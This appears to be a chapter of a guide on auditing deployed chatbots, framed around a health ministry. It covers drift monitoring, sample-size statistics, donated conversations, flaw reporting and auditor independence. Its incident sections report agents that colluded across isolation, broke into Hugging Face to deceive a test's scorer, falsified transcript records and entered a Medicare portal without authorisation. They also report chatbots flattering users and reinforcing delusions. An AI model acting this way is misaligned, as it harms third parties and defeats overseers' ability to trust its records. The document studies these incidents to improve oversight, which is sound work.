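Before paying for a full test, the ministry could ask native speakers to try about 30 harmless health questions on the chatbot in each language. If the chatbot can't answer them in Kanuri, it isn't ready for Kanuri-speaking patients, and the ministry can spend the money on a full test in Igbo instead. In any language that hasn't been tested, the ministry can still use the chatbot for opening hours and appointments, and pass questions about doses or distress to staff.

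## Monitoring a system after release

Suppose the ministry's chatbot passes its tests in March and opens to patients in April. In May, the developer shortens the chatbot's standing instructions to speed up its answers, and the chatbot stops asking how much a child weighs before suggesting a dose. The March result is now out of date, but neither patients nor auditors will know unless somebody repeats the test or studies real conversations.

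### What can change, and what an outsider can see

| What changes | Possible effect on patients | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Different knowledge and different refusals | The name in the menu, but often not the exact version behind it |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | The chatbot stops asking about a child's weight | Usually nothing, unless the developer publishes the text |
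| Filters | They block harmless questions about overdoses or let dangerous answers through | Blocked messages only |
| Tools, such as web search | Answers rely on web pages of uneven quality | Citations and menu options |
| Routing | Some patients get a weaker model | Very little, since a rule may apply only to certain accounts |
| Users | Parents start asking about newborns | Nothing, without surveys or real conversations |

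Ordinary accounts are enough to detect some of the hidden changes. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score the long-term effects of the same 40 presidential actions and 15 imaginary reforms, twice a day for 30 days before the US midterm elections. This produced 16,500 judgements. The scores were mostly stable. When two configurations judged the same action on the same day, one called it beneficial and the other harmful only about 4% of the time.

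Three of the services nevertheless changed during the month. Mistral moved the account to a new interface, and the first visible sign of this was a renamed option. The chatbot's average confidence in its judgements of presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and its comments became about three times as long. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments on six days, and on those days it also gave a later date for the end of its training data. A user could have noticed this only by asking the model about itself.

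The third change appeared only in the judgements. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 gave neutral scores more often. It scored 8% of actions as zero at one effort setting and 14% at the other, compared with at most 2.5% at other times. Vasilyev picked out those days after seeing the data, which exaggerates the contrast, but comparing the days before and after the release also showed differences on 11 of 12 measures. The cause is unknown. A monthly test could easily have missed the change.

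### Repeating a fixed test through the public product

The most direct way to monitor a chatbot is to ask it the same questions again and compare the answers. Auditors should do this through the product that patients use, because the API can give different results. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared API and chat interface results for seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems on nine benchmarks. Scores through the API were 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and repeated answers agreed 2.1 points more often. Adding publicly circulated system prompts to the API requests made the answers about as inconsistent as those in the chat interface, but it did not close the gap in scores. The researchers could not confirm that the API and the chat interface used exactly the same model version.

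Their procedure is a good starting point for the ministry's auditors:

1. Open several new accounts with the same subscription and settings.
2. Turn off memory, chat history and tools wherever the product allows it.
3. Send each prompt in a new chat from a fresh browser profile.
4. Repeat each prompt five times, rotating the accounts.
5. Remove the formatting, grade all the answers in the same way and check some by hand.

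The auditors also need to keep the prompts, grading rules and LLM judge the same so that they can compare results over time. If a product has no API, an auditor may want to build a copy that is easier to test. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends at least a small manual test to check that the copy behaves like the original.

Answers can also change because the world has changed. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12 models questioned almost daily from July to November 2024. The researchers wrote 573 questions and varied each in 22 ways, giving more than 12,000 prompts. To help distinguish changes in the systems from changes in the world, they included questions whose answers should stay the same throughout the campaign. A shift in those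 answers probably meant that the system had changed, while answers to other questions could reasonably follow events. The researchers found gradual drift and sudden shifts. Some shifts matched announced updates, and others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild, but they persisted across questions.

A fixed test misses some problems. Cen and colleagues could not follow up a strange answer with a new question without giving up the clean comparison. Turning off memory and web search makes rounds easier to compare, but patients may have both turned on. The developer may also recognise the questions over time, so the auditors should hold some back for later rounds.

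### How many prompts, and how many false alarms

Suppose the chatbot gave unsafe answers to 2% of the prompts in March, and the auditors want to detect a rise to 4%. They accept a 5% chance of signalling a change when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. For rates p₁ and p₂, each round needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

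prompts. Here that is 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140. Detecting a rise to 3% would take about 3,800. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid overloading the services and triggering bot detection. At that rate, a round of 1,140 prompts takes about 23 hours.

If the auditors run the test every week and nothing changes, they should expect 52 × 0.05, or 2.6, false alarms a year. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. This calculation treats the weekly tests as independent. If the auditors compare every week with the same small March sample, and that sample happened to contain unusually few unsafe answers, the false alarms will come in clusters. A larger initial sample reduces this problem.

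One remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 tests, which raises the requirement to about 2,490 prompts a week. Another is to act on an alarm only if a fresh sample shows a change in the same direction. With a precise baseline, this cuts the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 6%, but there is only a 64% chance that both tests detect a real doubling on the first attempt.

Vadlamani and colleagues recommend treating monitoring as a statistical problem of detecting violations under uncertainty, and point to methods for making decisions as data arrive. For example, auditors who want to detect a rise in the rate of unsafe answers from 2% to 4% can keep a running score that starts at 1. Each unsafe answer doubles the score, because such an answer is twice as likely at the higher rate. Each safe answer multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. The auditors raise an alarm when the score reaches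 20. If the answers are independent and the true rate stays at 2%, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditors check. If the rate is 4% from the start, they will need about 400 answers on average. But the score falls during months when the rate is low, so a later rise takes longer to detect unless the auditors restart the score, and each restart creates another chance of a false alarm.

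### Test accounts that imitate users

Auditors can test how the chatbot treats a distressed patient over an hour by setting up a test account, writing a profile of the patient to imitate, holding a whole conversation and grading each reply. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used this method in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, with 14 opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. A second language model played the user, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand for 20 turns.

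In the chat interface, GPT-4o produced three times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o's results were nearly twice as bad and GPT-5's were somewhat better, so an auditor could not correct API results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The researchers also compared their October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with August results on the same 14 openings from SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark by Sam Paech, who also co-wrote the study. In August, harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model's name had not changed. The exact ratios are uncertain because each condition had only 14 conversations and agreement between graders was moderate, but the reversal is too large to dismiss easily.

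Researchers have also tested chatbots by imitating teenagers. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) reports 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbot APIs. About half included an added instruction that the user was between 13 and 17 and needed extra protection. The other settings were the same, so the comparison measures the instruction's effect. It does not show whether a company's app can detect a teenager who hasn't given an age.

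A simulated user is always simpler than a real person. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, lists problems that also apply to chatbots. The platform may ban the simulated accounts, new accounts lack the long history that shapes what real users see, and each simulated teenager had only one interest. Costs limited the main part of the audit to four topics, one location and ten days.

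### Conversations that users donate

Researchers can ask real users for their chat histories instead of imitating patients. A typical study recruits volunteers, explains the risks and shows them how to export their data. Software then removes names and addresses, ideally before anything leaves the volunteer's computer, and a survey supplies details such as age. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a ChatGPT export includes the messages, their times and the model used. Researchers can therefore study changes that happened before their project began.

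For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected chat histories from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They identified 15,555 conversations about health among 202,590 in total. An LLM judge scored the replies for safety from 1 to 7, and the researchers called a conversation high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or less. The share of health conversations rated high-risk ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan.

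The judge then scored the replies again using a profile drawn from the same user's earlier conversations. This raised the share of replies rated high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice to fast, for example, may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone who has mentioned an eating disorder. A fixed test with a new account would miss this kind of error. However, the profile may have included information that ChatGPT could not use when it replied.

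These percentages measure risk as rated by an LLM judge, not injuries. One author read 400 conversations and found a specific fault in all 128 that the judge had rated high-risk, but no clinician confirmed these faults, and the check could not show how many dangerous replies the judge had missed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on the same donations, stresses that the sample does not represent the population. The sample includes only people on a paid-work platform who were willing to share their histories, and people with the most sensitive problems may well have refused.

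Donated conversations also make it hard to separate changes in the model from changes in its users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the high-risk share rose with each newer model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. The newer models may have given worse advice, or people may have begun to trust ChatGPT with harder questions. Auditors could distinguish between these explanations by sending the same sample of donated questions to each model that is still available.

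### Field studies and developers' own figures

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a four-week field study of an AI companion, found that the companion probed less as time went on. Changes in the kinds of situation users brought to it explained almost none of the decline, but the researchers could not fully rule out changes in how much users disclosed within those situations. The ministry could survey patients monthly about things chat logs don't record, such as whether they took the suggested dose and whether a nurse corrected it. However, patients forget, and those who were harmed may not reply.

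The developer can study far more conversations than any outsider. Its published summaries can reveal rare uses and sudden changes in demand, but it chooses the categories, the period covered and when to publish. Kirgis and colleagues note that independent evaluators have to take such reports at face value. The ministry's auditors should ask how the company sampled the conversations, how often its classifier mislabels conversations in Hausa, and how many conversations each percentage represents.

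### Data obtained by legal right

European law gives outsiders two routes to data that a developer might not volunteer. The first is Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. They can then donate it to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected conversations from 300 users this way. Researchers still depend on volunteers, but the company can't simply stop providing the data.

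The other route is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It was unclear whether the article covered chatbots until 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reported that this was the first such decision about an AI chatbot and that OpenAI had four months to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe two kinds of data access that should be available from January 2027. Article 40(4) lets officially vetted researchers request data to study systemic risks, such as those to public health or elections. Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers access to data already public on the service.

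The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. It is less clear how the law applies to conversations that don't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the argument is still untested. Article 40(12) will probably reveal little in any case, because most chatbot conversations are private. The Act also wouldn't help a Nigerian ministry much, because it concerns risks in the EU.

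Data obtained through legal access can also be incomplete. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what test accounts saw on TikTok and Instagram with what the platforms' research interfaces later returned, though some posts could have disappeared in the months between the two collections. Researchers with data from OpenAI should check it against test accounts or donated conversations.

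### The privacy of patients

The most informative evidence is often a conversation that the patient would not show to a relative. The conversation may also be about someone who never agreed to take part. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample, 11% of women's health conversations in Nigeria were about a dependent. Removing names does not solve the problem, because a rare illness, a village and a date may identify a patient. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US standards institute NIST, describes a trade-off between privacy and detail.

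Anonymity can also take away a donor's control over their data. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned people in its consent form that the researchers could not delete a history later, because nothing linked it to its donor. Keeping such a link lets researchers delete a history on request, but a thief could use the link to identify the donor.

The ministry could run the grading software on its own servers and let the auditors export only totals, excluding groups so small that individuals could be identified. Auditors couldn't find the software's mistakes from totals alone, so a few clinicians bound by medical confidentiality should read a random sample that includes conversations graded as safe. Patients should be able to refuse to have their conversations used without losing access to the chatbot. If many refuse, the report should give the number, since their conversations may differ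 from the rest.

### When the developer can recognise the auditors

A developer can easily recognise auditors' accounts if they are new and send hundreds of similar prompts from one network. It could give these accounts a better model or stricter filters, much as software in Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced emissions during official tests. It can also treat them differently unintentionally, for example when an anti-abuse system slows them down. Wang and colleagues used the same network and subscription tier throughout, but could not rule out hidden routing. The model may also detect that it is being tested, as some models did in the tests before release.

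To check whether their accounts get special treatment, the auditors could ask volunteers with long-standing accounts to send a random part of the test on the same day the auditors run it. If the auditors' accounts get clearly safer answers, they should investigate. Memory and personal settings could also explain the difference, so some volunteers should repeat the prompts with those features off. The ministry, unlike an uninvited researcher, can require the developer to record which model, instructions and filters produced each answer. Auditors could then compare the records for their own accounts with those for a random selection of patients. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have secure test environments that the company can neither observe nor influence, but the system tested there would still have to match the product patients use.

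### When an audit finding should lapse

A finding that was true in March should not stay on the ministry's website after the chatbot has changed. Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding list the conditions on which it depends and lose its standing automatically when one of them fails. They match the frequency of checks to the speed of change. The last column applies this to the ministry:

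| Speed of change | Type of check | What the ministry's auditors would do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, such as management and security | Thorough review once or twice a year | Find out who can approve changes to the dosing instructions |
| Occasional, such as a new model or a serious incident | Review triggered by the event | Repeat the dose and distress tests in English and Hausa |
| Fast, such as filters and user behaviour | Continuous automated checks | Run a short daily test and compare configuration records |

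The certificate might cover one model version, one set of instructions and filters, and the ministry's own app, for at most a year. The developer would announce planned changes in advance. If the daily test raised an alarm or a record showed an unannounced change, the auditors would suspend the finding while they investigated. Similar rules in information security and aviation already make a certificate depend on the holder continuing to meet its conditions.

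It is hard to decide which changes should suspend the certificate. The ministry will soon ignore suspensions if every corrected spelling mistake triggers one, but if only a new model counted, the shortened instructions in May would have gone unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for AI. The ministry could start cautiously by requiring a short test of any change to the model, instructions, filters or medicines database before the change reaches patients. While a finding is suspended, the chatbot would go back to drafting letters that clinicians read before sending.

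## Reporting flaws and investigating incidents

Suppose a nurse learns that the ministry's chatbot suggested an adult dose of a painkiller for a two-year-old when a parent asked in Hausa. When the nurse repeats the question, the answer is correct. The fault could lie in the ministry's instructions, its medicines database or the underlying model, which other health chatbots may also use.

### From discovery to repair

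The nurse first has to find out where to send a flaw report, a structured notice that a system has a defect. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they consulted didn't know which channels existed.

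They built FLARE-AI, an open-source form that can send one report to many recipients. It starts with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could somebody with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the reporter answers yes to the third question, the form stops the submission and directs them to the proper authority, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other answers determine what the form asks next. Six fields are compulsory, and the longest version of the form has 30. If the child took the dose and fell ill, the nurse is reporting an incident. If the parent noticed the mistake in time, the nurse is reporting a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to an incident.

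To fix a flaw, developers need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the 12 systems had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. The nurse can't see the version, so the ministry should add it from its own records, along with the exact question and answer.

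The developer then tries to reproduce the error, which takes repeated attempts because the chatbot's answers vary. A report that 3 of 20 attempts gave the dangerous dose is much more useful than one screenshot. Repeating the question without the ministry's instructions and database would help show whether the error comes from the model itself. The developer can rank the flaw using the same severity measures as an impact assessment, which would put a potentially fatal dose near the top.

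Software companies have an established routine for security flaws. A researcher reports the flaw privately, the company reproduces and repairs it, and the flaw gets a public identification number. If several companies use the same faulty code, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can bring them together. CERT normally publishes 45 days after the first report, which discourages companies from delaying. Longpre and colleagues consider AI flaw reporting decades behind the reporting of software security flaws.

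A software patch can often remove a bug completely, but retraining a model may only reduce the rate of dangerous answers from 15% to 1%, so copying the routine for software bugs won't be enough. The developer should report the rate before and after the fix, and the ministry's auditors should add variants of the nurse's question to their regular test.

When to publish a flaw depends largely on the answer to the form's second question. If criminals could use the flaw, publishing it before the repair puts people at risk. Secrecy about a wrong dose protects nobody, so the ministry should warn patients at once and send dose questions to staff until the repair works.

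When several developers' systems share a flaw, the reporter usually has to tell each developer. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. FLARE-AI produces a file that other organisations' software can read, suggests recipients and sends the file to those the reporter chooses. It doesn't store reports centrally, so attackers can't steal a collection of reports on unrepaired flaws from it, though they could still steal reports from a recipient.

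The evidence that FLARE-AI works is limited. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in 2025, and security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found. They pointed out ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team corrected. But the team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. A nurse may also find the form harder to use than a security researcher does.

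### What many complaints can reveal

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting people's complaints about one system over time and acting when they form a pattern, because a single error, such as a wrong dose, may be a rare accident. The proposal is based partly on VAERS, the US system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. After doctors noticed heart inflammation following COVID-19 vaccination, analysis of VAERS reports indicated that the higher risk was confined to younger men.

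Social media sometimes serves as a way to report chatbot flaws. In April 2025, users posted examples of an updated GPT-4o flattering them and encouraging them to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it. Dai and colleagues suggest that the complaints succeeded partly because the problem affected all kinds of users and made entertaining posts. Posts about a fault that affects only a small group, such as Hausa-speaking parents, are unlikely to spread widely. Reddit threads about delusions that had apparently developed over weeks of ChatGPT use also brought no comparable response.

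If the ministry knows how many people use its chatbot in each language, it can learn more from the complaints. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare a group's share of complaints with its share of users:

relative risk ≥ (share of complaints / share of users) / b

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. The number b is an upper limit on how many complaints the group makes per harmful event, compared with the average.

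Suppose the chatbot has 100,000 users, of whom 20,000 write in Hausa. The ministry receives 400 complaints about doses, 140 of them from Hausa speakers. Hausa speakers therefore make up 20% of users but 35% of complaints, which is 1.75 times their share of users. If they are at most 25% more likely than the average user to report a dose problem when they have one, their risk of having one is at least 1.75 / 1.25, or 1.4 times the average.

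The limit b is an assumption, and complaints alone can't confirm it. The method also can't clear a group that rarely complains. In this example, the complaint form is only in English:

| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Users who receive a dangerous dose | 800 (1%) | 400 (2%) |
| Share of those who complain | 10% | 2.5% |
| Complaints | 80 | 10 |
| Complaints per 1,000 users | 1.0 | 0.5 |

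The chatbot is twice as dangerous in Hausa, but the complaints make it look twice as safe. Collecting complaints for longer would only make that wrong conclusion look more certain. The ministry should offer the complaint form in Hausa and contact a random sample of users, whether or not they have complained. A sample of 2,000 Hausa speakers would include about 40 who had received a dangerous dose, of whom perhaps one would have complained.

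Dai and colleagues also designed statistical tests that allow for repeated checks as complaints arrive and for comparisons between many groups. In past vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, the tests identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the original data. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew what the tests should find. An outside group that collects complaints about a commercial chatbot may not know how many people in each group use it.

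### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

Dai and colleagues describe the entries in public incident databases as mostly news events connected with any AI system. The OECD's monitor gathers news headlines automatically, while the AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public. An entry can describe how a police force used face recognition, for example, without showing how often the software was wrong.

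The unit of counting also varies. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a Medicare statistics portal as one incident with five reports. Counting reports gives a different total from counting incidents, and neither total shows how many people an event harmed.

To calculate an incident rate, an auditor needs to know how much people used the systems. If a database lists 30 chatbot incidents one year and 60 the next, but use has tripled, the recorded rate has fallen by a third. The true rate may still have risen if journalists lost interest. Journalists also never hear about many incidents, especially in languages that few newsrooms cover. Auditors can still use the databases to find kinds of harm that an audit plan has overlooked and to choose cases to investigate.

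### An outside inquiry at OpenAI

An outside inquiry tries to establish what happened in one incident and why. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR published guidance on investigating AI systems that act against people's intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises the access it asks for. METR agreed terms with OpenAI for its own inquiry the day after publishing the guidance, and they gave it considerably less:

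| Access in the guidance | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Permission to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the activity |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
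| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | None, for the same reason |

Six of the seven agreed questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice because the first data had gaps.

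The extra visits improved the evidence. OpenAI had selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so it was a poor basis for estimating how many agents stayed out of the attack. The last set included nearly 1,200 agents that had used a shared message board, whether or not they joined the attack.

The agents were supposed to work in isolation on a test of hacking ability, but about 1,200 of them found ways to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into in the required way, and the investigators concluded that impossible tasks had led agents to look for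 ways to cheat.

After tracing a random sample of 100 messages to their senders, the investigators concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. But agents had falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and they couldn't rule out subtler changes. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, using about $400,000 of credits. The same model had taken part in the attack, and it made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. The explanations of the agents' motives therefore deserve less confidence than the evidence that they cooperated.

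In October, METR argued in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that companies should protect the tools that record AI behaviour as critical security infrastructure. Before relying on an agent's logs, an auditor would therefore need to check whether the agent could have altered them.

The inquiry could not settle whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also did not cover safeguards, the extent of the security damage, OpenAI's planned repairs or the company's own investigation. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed people who said that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after the threat had been contained. None of the inquiry's seven questions addressed this claim.

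OpenAI published its own account on the same day. It is 37 pages long and the outside report is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that advisers including the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings. METR and Redwood didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

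On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on the outside report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the investigation's restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and a law requiring companies to grant it after serious incidents. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views have some merit, since OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts but also set the limits of the inquiry.

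The case soon reached Congress. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems doing (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). He also addressed patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate further incidents.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian government depended on OpenAI to learn that anything had happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in parliament:

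| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending enters the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
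| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies have been told | 92 |

OpenAI had known for at least 29 days before it sent the email, and the government then took nine days to pass the news to its senior officials. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public and described a "security vulnerability". Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* defines such risks as weaknesses that can lead to an attack or a data breach, but here the intrusion had already happened. FLARE-AI's first question is designed to establish whether this is the case. A clearer warning to a staffed emergency contact might have saved several days.

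Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that the government disclosed the incident on 24 September and that the prime minister criticised OpenAI's response. Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and its handling of the incident. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer would appear before a parliamentary committee.

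OpenAI, whose agent broke in, told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. An outside investigator would check this by comparing the agent's transcript with the portal's server logs and looking for actions that appear in only one of them. After nearly three months some logs may be gone, so the health ministry should keep its own logs for at least a year. Where the law sets no deadline for reporting an incident, the ministry's contract with the developer can require the developer to phone within a day of discovering one and to preserve every related transcript.

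## Keeping the auditor independent

METR accepts no money from AI companies, but OpenAI still shaped METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in by deciding which models and records the investigators could see. A company under audit usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee, controls access and can hire someone else next time. Each of these powers can soften the findings, even if everyone involved is honest.

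### How honest auditors come to soften findings

Suppose the developer of the health ministry's chatbot needs an independent audit, and qualified auditors disagree about how seriously to take doses that are slightly too high. Half of them would pass the chatbot. If somebody picks an auditor at random, the chatbot has a 50% chance of passing. If the developer can talk to three auditors before hiring one, the chance that at least one of them would pass it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The developer can then hire an auditor who favors the chatbot, even though that auditor will report exactly what it believes.

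Payment affects borderline judgements. An auditor that depends on one client for its income may repeat a failed test before reporting it, but accept a pass the first time. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial audits in which such incentives biased findings towards what management wanted.

A company can influence an audit by controlling access, even if it never refuses access outright. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* observes that the access an evaluator gets shapes its entire method. If logs arrive two weeks into a three-week audit, the auditors may drop the question that required them. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators who want access to a company's future models may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead the company to exclude them.

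The power to replace auditors can also lead them to soften their findings. An auditor who hopes to return next year may call a weak filter an "area for improvement", sincerely believing that a good relationship will protect patients better than one harsh report.

### Enron, Wirecard and the Boeing 737 MAX

Arthur Andersen audited the US energy company Enron and also worked for it as a consultant. Enron paid Andersen about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen therefore risked losing its consulting fees as well as its audit fee if it upset Enron, and it had to judge work it had helped design. After Enron collapsed in 2001, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 restricted consulting for audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects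 their work and can punish them.

The reform did not end auditors' dependence on their clients, and PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly raised concerns about carelessness and box-ticking. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years.

Auditors who do not need to win contracts can still face pressure if their careers depend on the company they audit. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees certify aircraft on its behalf, and Boeing ended up certifying 96% of the parts of its own 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In internal surveys of the employees who represented the FAA, 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. A 2020 law limited self-certification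 of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protection.

### Where the comparison fails

AI auditors have more room to be lenient than financial auditors, and their leniency is harder to prove, because no criteria for auditing frontier AI are both widely accepted and detailed enough. An inspector who reopens an AI audit may find only that another expert would have asked different questions. In a financial audit, the inspector can often show that the auditor broke a rule, since accountants have detailed rules for matters such as recording a loan.

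AI auditors also have fewer clients. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If a firm audited only the six AI companies that have agreed to hire outside auditors, and earned the same from each, every client would provide about 17% of its income. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could also work for smaller AI companies. AI developers have mostly admitted outsiders by choice, whereas a listed company has to have an auditor.

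### The AI Evaluator Forum's letter and standard

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the network, and more than 200 people have signed the letter. The letter is about evaluators who work inside AI companies, but its five conditions would suit most auditors who need confidential information.

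| Condition | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: the company does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it and pays nothing that depends on the findings. The evaluator keeps editorial control, and discloses and mitigates conflicts of interest | Consulting work like Andersen's, or a bonus for a pass | Ordinary fees and the hope of more work; how much business is "significant" |
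| Different viewpoints: the company admits several expert organisations, which can report where they disagree | One evaluator's blind spot deciding the result | The company may still choose all of them, and they may think alike |
| Transparency: evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board. Redactions are limited in time and purpose | A confidentiality agreement that buries an embarrassing finding | Who decides whether a passage endangers security or reveals a trade secret |
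| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | Evaluators keeping quiet because they fear ruin | A company that gives another reason for not inviting the evaluator back |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties | An audit of selected documents and a showcase version | The exception may cover the conversations that would reveal harm |

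These conditions restrict the company's powers to pay, exclude and punish. They do much less about its power to choose.

AEF-1, which the Forum published in December 2025, is a standard and checklist for individual evaluations. SecureBio, a Forum member that tests models for biological risks, describes how it applies the main terms:

- Access and resources: the evaluator seeks adequate access and discloses what it received. Readers are then less likely to mistake a limited test for a thorough one, but the company need not provide more.
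- Conflicts of interest: the developer cannot control the evaluator or make payment depend on results, and the evaluator discloses other conflicts. A fixed fee is still acceptable.
- Analytic autonomy: the evaluator chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the text. This stops a company from rewriting the conclusions, but a narrow contract can still keep a difficult subject out of the evaluation.
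- Methods and results: the evaluator publishes enough detail for readers to interpret the results. Secret test questions may still prevent others from repeating the work.
- Sensitive information: the evaluator can withhold dangerous details and protected intellectual property, but the developer cannot remove results because they are unfavourable. Readers still have to trust the evaluator's account of what is missing.

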